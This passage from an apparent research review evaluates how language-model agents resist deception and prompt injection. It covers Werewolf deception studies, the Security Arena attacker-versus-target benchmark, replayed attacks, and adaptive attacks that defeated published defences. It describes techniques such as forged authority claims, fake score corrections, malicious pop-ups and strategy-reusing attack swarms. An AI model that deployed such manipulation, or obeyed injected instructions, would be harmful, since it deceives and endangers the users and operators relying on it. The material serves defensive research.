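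The transcripts differ in length as well as in the quality of the lies, averaging nearly 30,000 words for a GPT-4o game and about 430 for a human game. The detector also drew on the other players' accusations, so poor detective work by the innocent GPT-4o players could have lowered its success rate as much as good lying by the mafia.

People and models never played each other. Researchers would need to put both in the mafia role against the same innocent players to find out which lies better.

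### Roles and actual lies

*Hidden in Plain Text* counts everything a mafia member says as a lie. This doesn't work because deceptive players can also tell the truth, as Patel's Demon did when it won the village's trust with a true accusation.

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers measure when they use roles in this way, analysing 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models. A seer reports inspections and a witch talks about potions, so comparing all werewolves with all good players partly measures what each role has to talk about. The researchers therefore compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers.

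Werewolves still used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, so the liars did not simply sound more confident or more hesitant. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but this difference came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words or word units.

Human raters who did not know the roles found a more meaningful difference. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored werewolves about 0.4 higher for defending themselves at excessive length. Five language models also identified a speaker's side from a single statement with 61% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

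These results show that a player's side affects how it talks, but not that anyone has detected a lie. Werewolves know who their teammates are and have a different goal, which can affect even their true statements. A simple program separated the werewolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it also separated villagers from the special roles on their own side with 90% accuracy. It evidently recognised roles well, even among players with no reason to deceive.

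Testers could avoid much of this problem by scoring only claims that can be checked against the game's record, such as "I am the seer" or "I inspected Ben last night and he is a werewolf." This would miss deception through true statements, but the statements counted as lies would actually be lies.

### Lying as part of the rules

A model that lies when playing a werewolf is following the rules of the game, and is no more dishonest than a poker player who bluffs. Game scholars call the space in which ordinary social rules are suspended the "magic circle". Olson and colleagues accept that this suspension undermines many game-based tests of deception, and they designed their game partly to address the problem. The game has ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital, an insurance company and a police force. All ten use the same underlying rules, and none forces a player to defect.

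The theme made a large difference. Claude defected 24% of the time in the fantasy theme, 26% in a theme about criminals, where defecting means siding with undercover police, and at most 2% in each of the others. This supports the objection, at least for Claude, because its behaviour in an obvious game poorly predicted its behaviour in a more serious setting.

Together, the 12 models cooperated 60% of the time in the fantasy theme and 73% across the other nine, but their lowest rate, 54%, was in a realistic theme about a financial crisis. The story clearly affects cooperation, but whether it resembles a game or real life doesn't fully explain how. Even the realistic themes have rules and points, so a model could still treat them as a game.

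A model's training, as well as the game's rules, affects how often it defects. When the researchers removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, the Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often under the same rules, though the Qwen and Llama models changed less.

In a test of robustness, how the villager would behave outside the game matters more than how the werewolf would. The rules don't require the villager to believe lies, so falling for one is a real mistake. But the villager knows from the rules that some players are lying. A purchasing agent usually gets no such warning, and most of the messages it reads are honest, so it may be easier to fool than the same model playing a villager. Resisting lies in Werewolf is therefore weaker evidence about how a model will handle ordinary work than falling for them is.

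### Resistance or general reasoning

A model that plays the villager better may simply reason better. Winning requires remembering who said what, knowing the rules and comparing several explanations, all of which would also help in a puzzle with no liars. Patel attributes the rise in ratings during 2026 to better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. In the belief-shift study, larger models were also better at telling werewolves from villagers before they read the accusation.

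The cause of an agent's resistance to manipulation matters for predicting how the agent will do in other tasks, though it may not matter to somebody choosing an agent, as long as the agent resists. If the resistance comes entirely from careful reasoning, it might disappear in a task that leaves no time to reason, or one in which nothing in the record contradicts the lie.

The evidence suggests that reasoning helps with some lies but not others. The largest models discounted accusations from players they distrusted, and the smallest did not. But when the accuser was a trusted player on the werewolves' side, the largest models moved further towards believing the accusation than the smallest did (1.00 against 0.72). In Olson and colleagues' games, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser but ranked second from last overall. Neither result is conclusive, because model size and overall rank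 are only rough measures of reasoning.

A more direct test would give a model the same game record twice, once as the players saw it and once with every false claim marked as unreliable. The marked version still requires all the deduction, but the model no longer has to decide whom to believe. If a model finds the werewolves in the marked version but misses them in the original, it can reason well enough but is easy to deceive.

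## Contests in which one model attacks another at work

An agent at work, unlike a villager in Werewolf, usually gets no warning that somebody is trying to deceive it. Security Arena, the benchmark Jain and colleagues present in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recreates this situation by giving the target an ordinary job and letting the opponent write part of the material the target has to process.

### How a match works

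The benchmark has 21 scenarios. Each specifies the target's job, the part of the input that the opponent controls, and a program that checks whether the target has failed. In eleven scenarios the opponent plants instructions or false claims in material such as an invoice or an email, and in six it tries to extract private data. These five scenarios feature in most of the follow-up experiments:

| The target's job | What the opponent writes | The target fails if it |
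|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a conference paper with low review scores | The authors' rebuttal | Accepts the paper |
| Helping with code, with an earlier user's password in view | A request for help | Reveals the password |
| Listing action items from a meeting | Part of the transcript | Puts a prohibited account number in a task |
| Selling goods in a game | A message claiming authority over the game | Quotes a price of zero |
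| Reviewing code with a security flaw | An argument for approval | Approves the code |

The opponent gets up to 15 attempts, and the match ends at its first success. After each failure, it sees the target's reply and the checker's feedback. The target starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, like an agent that handles each email separately. Lambda, the cloud-computing company where the researchers work, used the same rule when it ran a public competition with these scenarios. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* explains that the rule also prevents a target from blocking all later requests once it has detected one attack.

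### How the program decides

Seventeen of the 21 checks start from a specific field in the target's answer, such as the verdict on the paper, and four mainly search the text. Fields are preferable because, as Jain says in *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a 2026 conference talk, keyword matching and simple model judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks. A target that quotes a suspicious instruction to reject it uses the same keywords as one that obeys it.

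These checks can also miss real failures, including secrets that appear inside refusals. When Jain and colleagues searched each full answer for the protected text, successes in their main experiment rose from 108 to 152. The count against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25 to 48 and the count against GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, which reversed their order. Some of the extra cases reveal nothing new because the answer only repeats text that the opponent had supplied. Neither count is clearly right, so it is uncertain which of these two models did better overall.

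The checks also count some harmless answers as failures. For example, the code reviewer fails if it approves the code, even when the opponent has already submitted a repaired version.

### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Each of the nine pairings played five matches in each of the 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 matches. The table shows what the attack success rate (ASR) against each target would have been if the matches had stopped earlier.

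| Attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

In an earlier abstract, Jain and colleagues gave the range after 15 attempts as 8.3% to 19.0%, so the exact figures matter less than the rise over repeated attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have thought all three models were almost immune.

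Repeated attempts alone, without adaptation, could produce much of the rise. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several messages, warns that a higher success rate may reflect a larger search budget. Gemini failed on the attacker's first attempt in 3 of 315 matches. If attempts were independent, that rate would produce at least one failure in 13.4% of matches after 15 attempts, not far below the 16.8% observed. For all three targets together, the same calculation gives 4.7%, compared with 11.4% observed. However, the targets failed on the first attempt in only three of 945 matches, so the true first-attempt rate could plausibly be 0.9%, which would give 13%.

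The timing of the successes is harder to explain by repetition. If an opponent learns nothing between attempts, its first attempt should on average win at least as many matches as any later one, because the easiest matches are won first. In these matches, opponents won 3 times on the first attempt and 32 times on the next two combined. Either they learned something from the first reply, or they tended to start with a cautious attempt.

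### What the opponent gains by remembering

The experiment that removed the opponent's memory partly answers this question. Opponents that could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 matches, and opponents that could not won none of 36. Both had 15 attempts per match, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. Two of the 13 wins were approvals of repaired code, but excluding them still leaves a large gap of 11 wins to none.

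The benefit of memory depended heavily on which model was attacking. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 matches with memory, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. The experiment covered only three scenarios (the password, the meeting and the code review), so the size of the effect in other scenarios is unknown.

An opponent without memory can't learn from the target's replies. It also can't tell what it has already tried, so it may write nearly the same message 15 times. Testing a third group of opponents that see their own earlier messages but not the replies would show how much of the gain from memory comes from varying the messages and how much from learning about the target.

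Opponents can also learn from one case to the next. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an attacking system that keeps notes on what worked in earlier cases and against other models. They compared it with an opponent that remembered only its attempts in the current case. Against four targets not used in training, the notes raised the average success rate by 19.8% with one attacking model and 17.8% with another.

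With this preparation, the system succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9 of 21 test cases (42.9%) within ten attempts, and 6 of those successes (28.6% of all cases) came on the first attempt, before it had any feedback from the case. The near-zero first-attempt success rates in Security Arena therefore apply only to opponents that begin each match with no experience.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a similar effect in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 simulated tool-use cases, 16 copies of a model searched together for an attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attackers were also Gemini 3.8 Flash and started every case without stored strategies, they succeeded in 9% of cases within 150 attempts. When they could save successful strategies and reuse them in later cases, they succeeded in 39%. With the stronger Gemini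 4 Argon as the attacker, the same change raised the success rate from 65% to 95%.

### What the target gains by remembering

Jain and colleagues also let the target keep its memory, which cut the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The average conceals very different results in the three scenarios they used, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the opponent throughout:

| Scenario | Opponent's wins, target starts afresh | Opponent's wins, target remembers |
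|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Conference paper | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the meeting scenario, perhaps because a target that sees several versions of the same transcript notices that the same account number keeps turning up. Memory gave little or no protection in the other two jobs.

The opponent in these matches had also been told, wrongly, that the target would forget. When the researchers told it that the target would remember, it did even worse, winning 8 of 54 matches. Accurate information shouldn't hurt a skilled attacker, so the new instructions were probably less effective overall. With them, the opponent also did badly against targets that started afresh, winning 2 of 54 matches compared with 31 under the original instructions.

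It would therefore be risky to conclude that memory makes agents safer. An opponent can build up to a request gradually over a lasting conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, found that messages that look harmless on their own can be effective attacks as part of a conversation. An opponent designed for such conversations might do better against a target with memory than against one without it.

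### Different jobs expose different weaknesses

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the three targets differed greatly in individual scenarios. The researchers repeated two of the most lopsided scenarios with more matches, first with all three models as opponents and then with only Claude Opus 4.6.

| Scenario and experiment | Opponent's wins against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
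|---|---|---|---|
| Password, main experiment | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Password, three opponents | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Password, one opponent | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Paper, main experiment | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Paper, three opponents | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Paper, one opponent | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Picking scenarios because they show a large gap between models tends to exaggerate the gap, but these gaps persisted in new matches. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly the worst at keeping the password secret, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst at rejecting false claims of authority.

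The transcripts show two kinds of mistake. In one match, Claude Opus 4.6 told the opponent that it couldn't share another user's credentials, then accidentally revealed the password while explaining how to encode special characters. In another, a rebuttal ended with a forged correction to the reviewers' scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated it as genuine and accepted the paper. Only the second mistake resembles the purchasing agent's trust in a forged email.

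An overall rate averages over these weaknesses, so it depends on which jobs the benchmark includes. Without the password scenario, the number of successes in the main experiment would fall from 25 to 16 against Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 30 to 29 against GPT-5.4. For a company that wants an agent to judge papers, the result for that job is more useful than the average.

The choice of opponent matters just as much. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its matches as the opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. In repeated runs of the paper scenario, GPT-5.4 won none of its 20 matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini won 15 of 20 against a copy of itself. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the opponent would have missed Gemini's worst weakness.

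Jain and colleagues report that the three opponents together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone. But they also played three times as many matches. No two opponents produced the same successful message, so the combined totals are the sums of their separate counts, and the best opponent might have found even more if it had played all the matches itself. The paper scenario is a better argument for using several opponents.

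### One paragraph about trusting sources

As a defence, the researchers next added a paragraph to the target's instructions. It said that later additions to a document may be injected, and that the target should trust the main part if an addition contradicts it. Over six scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the opponent, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% (110 of 270 matches) to 25.9% (70 of 270).

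| Scenario | Opponent's wins without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Game merchant | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Vendor assessment | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Meeting | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Code review | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Password | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The paragraph stopped the attacks that relied on false authority, which in this experiment had worked only on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 40 successes it prevented, 31 were against that model. It made no difference to the password scenario, which is unsurprising because an opponent can ask for help with code without contradicting anything in the document.

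This is a fairer test of a defence than the one in *Profit is the Red Team*, which mainly reused old opponents. Here the opponent wrote new attacks against the defended target and could react to its replies, but it had only 15 attempts. An attacker with more attempts might find a false claim that doesn't look like a late addition.

The paragraph could also make the target ignore honest corrections, which often arrive late and contradict what came before. If a reviewer really did enter the wrong score, a target that follows the rule would ignore the correction. In a small check with ordinary questions, 22 of 30 answers were helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. The questions were not saved, so it is unclear whether any involved an honest correction.

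### Replaying recorded attacks

Anyone can resend the sequence of messages from a successful match. Jain and colleagues replayed each sequence from 62 successful matches three times against each of the three models. Because the messages were fixed, the opponent could no longer respond to what the target did.

The recorded attacks worked in 67.2% of 186 trials on the model that had originally failed, and in 11.8% of 372 trials on the other two models.

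The first figure shows how much chance is involved. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, and a third of the replays failed even though the target was nominally the same model.

The second figure depends heavily on where the attacks came from:

| Model the attack was found on | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.6 | On GPT-5.4 | On Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
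| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro about as often as attacks found on Gemini itself, but the Gemini attacks rarely worked on other models. Because 38 of the 62 sequences came from Gemini, they pulled down the average success rate on other targets, which would have been about 17% if each source model had counted equally. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a public contest, Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred between models, but that contest used different tasks and targets.

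These results point to a problem with static tests built from recorded attacks. Such a test is hardest for the model the attacks were developed against. A new model may score well because the attacks were tailored to another model's weaknesses, and its own may remain undiscovered.

### The same model in different software

In the public competition, held on the AgentBeats platform in March and April 2026, every team used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and could change only the harness, the software around the model. Each team could enter an attacker and a defender. The final rounds used the 21 scenarios described above, which the teams had not seen, and allowed ten attempts per match.

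Opponents won 3,439 of 17,584 matches, or 19.6%. Their success rate ranged from 5.7% against the strongest defending harness to 32.2% against the weakest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. The three frontier models in the main experiment, which shared one harness, were only 8.9 points apart. The two experiments differ in their opponents and attempt limits, but the software around a model can clearly have a large effect on how often attacks succeed. Opponents succeeded 29.6% of the time against the organisers' basic harness, and several teams cut that rate by about 70% without changing the model.

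Part of the spread comes from crashes. The totals above leave out 838 matches in which the defending software failed, just over half of them from the team with the lowest rate. In the original records, all 838 count as wins for the opponent. Including them would widen the spread to 44.7 points. Removing the two teams that crashed most often narrows the spread to 23.7 points, which is still large.

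A harness could also get a low rate by refusing everything. To prevent this, Lambda tested each defender on ordinary requests and counted its score only if it was helpful. If a new version failed, the competition used the team's last version that had passed. According to Jain and colleagues, the median team passed 96.6% of these ordinary tasks on the first attempt and 99.1% within three. The team with the second-lowest ASR, 8.5%, passed 97.8% on the first attempt. Security and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across all teams, so refusal doesn't seem to explain the best results.

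But that evidence has gaps. A language model judged the answers, and the records don't identify which one. The ordinary tasks came from ten practice scenarios, so a harness that was helpful in those could still be too suspicious in new ones. The software versions that did these tasks may also differ from the ones that played the final rounds.

New scenarios in the final rounds noticeably affected attackers' rankings. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that two teams moved at least 13 places between the public ranking and the final one. The team that fell had written software to recognise each type of scenario and choose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had relied on general methods. A public leaderboard with fixed scenarios would have rewarded the first team for preparation that was of little use in other scenarios.

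Lambda also grouped 1,433 winning attacks by how they tried to persuade the target. Four groups, together 46% of the attacks, each worked in several scenarios. In one, the opponent invented an earlier approval, which fooled both an expense clerk and an agent that reorders stock. The other six groups were each concentrated in a single scenario, so some weaknesses are specific to one job.

About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, often differing by only one word. Lambda concludes that the one word made the difference. But the wording may not be the cause, because in the replay test even an identical message often failed the second time. Sending both versions repeatedly would show whether the wording mattered.

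Harnesses affect behaviour even when nobody is attacking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules using five harnesses. Of the four, one model followed the rules most often (93.6% of cases) when the harness included a reviewer, and least often (82.1%) when the model had to search for the policy. The uncertainty ranges of models ranked next to each other overlap, so the exact rankings are unreliable, but testing with a single harness could easily lead someone to choose the wrong model.

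### Small samples, simulated actions and reluctant opponents

Most combinations of scenario, opponent and target in the main experiment had only five matches. An opponent that loses all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. In the game-merchant scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 won none of its five matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers later tested the same pair without the added paragraph, it won 10 of 15. Either the first result was bad luck or something about the models or set-up had changed in the meantime.

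The overall success rates also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in practice. The researchers chose scenarios that separated strong attackers from weak ones, aimed for tasks in which evenly matched models would succeed between 30% and 70% of the time, and revised or dropped scenarios that didn't fit. The averages are still useful for comparing models or defences under the same conditions.

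The targets had no real tools. The home-automation agent, for instance, fails if it lists a door as unlocked, but there is no actual door or software to block the command. A real agent might do better because it has software that blocks harmful commands, or worse because it can take many steps and each one gives an opponent another chance to manipulate it. The benchmark measures whether the model makes the wrong decision, which is only one factor in whether the whole system does harm.

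Opponents may also refuse to attack, because developers train models not to help with hacking or fraud. GPT-5.4's low success rate as an opponent could reflect such refusals, less skill at deception, or both. Human attackers have no such training, so a target that resists these opponents may still fail against a person.

Stronger opponents will probably also find more successful attacks. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of cases within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A tester who used only the weaker models would have given Argon a perfect score.

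## Fixed and adaptive attacks compared on the same defences

Testers can measure the effect of adaptive attacks by keeping the defended agent the same and changing only the attacks. Several studies did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for prompt injection, and most found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Adaptation explains only part of the difference, because better-prepared attacks, extra attempts and cases that are harder to defend also raise the success rate.

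### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences that other researchers and companies had developed against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that an automated search has tuned.
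- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate programs that screen text for attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with a harmless request and treats a repeated action as a sign of injection.

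Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. These tests usually used fixed attacks, or general search methods not adapted to the defence.

The automated opponents that Nasr and colleagues used keep the most promising attempts and write new ones based on them, much like the search for profitable bargaining instructions. In one version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. In another, reinforcement learning improves the attacking model, which gets 32 sessions of five attempts on each case and can read how the defence works. The researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so their results are not a ranking of the 12 defences.

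Most of the defences failed in more than 90% of cases. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, 98% against RPO, and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The table gives results for the rewriting search on AgentDojo for two of the four models tested. The stored attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
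|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence, including a useless one, would get a perfect score in a static test on that model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time.

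Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their results on three of the four models support this, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This is a large drop for 80 cases, although the search's results vary considerably between runs. The researchers expect a bigger attack budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. The filter evidently blocked a lot of harmless material.

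Giving the opponent information about the defence also affects the score. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with that information.

### Human attackers on the same cases

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with 40 challenges, over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see what the agent did with their text and then try again. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

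That comparison is between a crowd of people and a single run of an automated search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that the defences can fail, but weaker evidence that a typical human attacker does better than the search.

The contest also shows that success rates per submission can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. This 96% reduction overstates the protection against an attacker who can keep trying, because they need only one success. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers, since participants differed in skill and effort and weren't randomly assigned to the two versions.

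### A ranking that reverses

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences and a new one of their own, RETA, on two small models. They used five families of stored attacks and six adaptive methods, most of which allowed between 80 and 260 queries per case. These are the results on AgentDojo for Qwen3-4B:

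| Defence | Average, stored attacks | Average, adaptive | Highest, stored attacks | Highest, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
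| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 7.5% |

For the seven existing defences, the highest rate averaged 21.7% with stored attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard had the lowest average against stored attacks and the highest against adaptive ones, so a developer who chose by the stored-attack results would have picked the worst defence for an adaptive opponent. Yet PIGuard was the most resistant filter in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so an adaptive ranking may not carry over to other models and opponents either.

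He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Some of the rise may therefore have come from using cases that were easier to attack. Running the stored attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much. It would also help explain why the average hardly changed for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the undefended model.

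### Pop-ups aimed at web agents

Pop-up windows can also carry attacks on agents that shop online. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made 180 pages for each of two types of agent. One type sees only a screenshot, and the other also gets a list of the elements it can click. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, but clicking them leads to something harmful, such as a download or a fake sign-in page.

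The adaptive opponent had a description of each defence and could test up to ten versions of a page, including the original. The researchers then ran the best version three more times. Averaged over the defences, the attack success rate rose from about 78% to 92% for screenshot-only agents and from about 81% to 92% for the others.

Most of the defences had already failed at least 87% of the time against the fixed pages, so adaptation was not the main reason for the high final rates. It mattered most for SnapGuard, a filter that inspects screenshots. The attack success rate against SnapGuard rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for screenshot-only agents and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the others. SnapGuard's good initial score was partly an accident, because it measures how visually complex a page is, and plain borders in many of the fixed screenshots triggered it.

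The fixed pages were new to the defences. Several of these defences had kept the attack success rate near zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly state the harmful request. A new set of fixed attacks thus revealed most of the weaknesses before any adaptive search began.

Zhang and colleagues also reused the adapted pages on two other models, where the pages worked in 84% to 95% of runs on average. By contrast, attacks recorded in Security Arena rarely worked on a different model. The web result may be weak evidence of how well adaptation transfers, because these agents fall for pop-ups so easily. Even the fixed pages had worked about 90% of the time on the original agents without a defence.

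### Preparation and adaptation

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) varied the attacker against the same two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, with no added defence. Their program, AutoPI, works through a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped under 34 broader techniques, then revises the failed injections using another model's diagnosis of what went wrong. In a second mode, it ignores the list and only revises AgentDojo's stored attack.

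Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers, including PIMiner (the note-keeping system from *Agent Against Agent*) and Climbing the Hill (a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack). Giving each attacker the same number of attempts would have been a poor basis for comparison because, including training, one attempt took 0.6 seconds of GPU time for AutoPI and 14.5 seconds for PIMiner. For Qwen, they therefore limited every attacker in the table to the amount of computation AutoPI used in its full run through the list.

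| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success on Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's stored attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, full list | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, reworking the stored attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

(The last column comes from runs in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had 100 attempts.)

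Climbing the Hill was the most successful, but it writes all its attempts for a scenario in advance, so it doesn't adapt to the target's replies. It had learned from other targets during training, and its first attempt alone worked in 42.6% of scenarios. Nearly half of the gap between 10.4% and 84.1% therefore comes from starting with a better attack, and the rest from making more attempts. A static test could store those texts and be much harder than AgentDojo's template.

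AutoPI uses the target's replies, and its success rate rose from 10.4% to 68.2% when it reworked the stored attack. The target ran with randomness turned off, so resending the same text would have made little difference. But the gain could come from trying hundreds of varied texts as well as from the feedback. Unlike the memory experiment in Security Arena, the study has no version of this mode without feedback to help separate the two.

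Adaptive attackers also miss some weaknesses. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's full list broke about half as many scenarios but succeeded with more techniques. Its lead comes partly from how techniques are counted, because the list that guides its search also defines which ones count. When each attacker is compared on the same number of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

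Damianakis and Psounis also cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had been free to use that technique and evidently didn't exploit it fully.

### Defences that held

In the AutoPI study, the stored attack worked against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 4 of 97 scenarios, and no adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 6, even with up to 601 attempts per scenario. With so few scenarios, the true success rate for the best attackers could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. A mid-sized open model wrote AutoPI's attacks, and a stronger one might do better, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini.

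RETA trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack by its wording. None of the six attack methods that He and colleagues tried against it succeeded in more than 3 of 40 cases. This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, because all six methods could search for attacks that worked against the finished defence. But with only 40 cases, the true success rate of the most effective method could be as high as 20%.

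The opponents may also have been fairly weak. Their success rate against MetaSecAlign never exceeded 25%, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger MetaSecAlign model. The strongest method in the newer study copied that search but had 200 queries per case instead of 800. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but somebody should repeat the RETA test with a stronger opponent before anyone relies on the result.

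RETA also interferes with the user's task. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed it in 55.8% of cases with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. On Llama 3.1 8B, attackers succeeded 9 times out of 240 against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign, which is not a meaningful difference.

Other defences restrict what the agent can do, even if an attack has misled it. Damianakis and Psounis replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen against three such systems, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again. These figures are lower limits because AutoPI didn't adapt to the new defences, though Damianakis and Psounis note that the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* also had a success rate below 10% against all three. The defences reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points.

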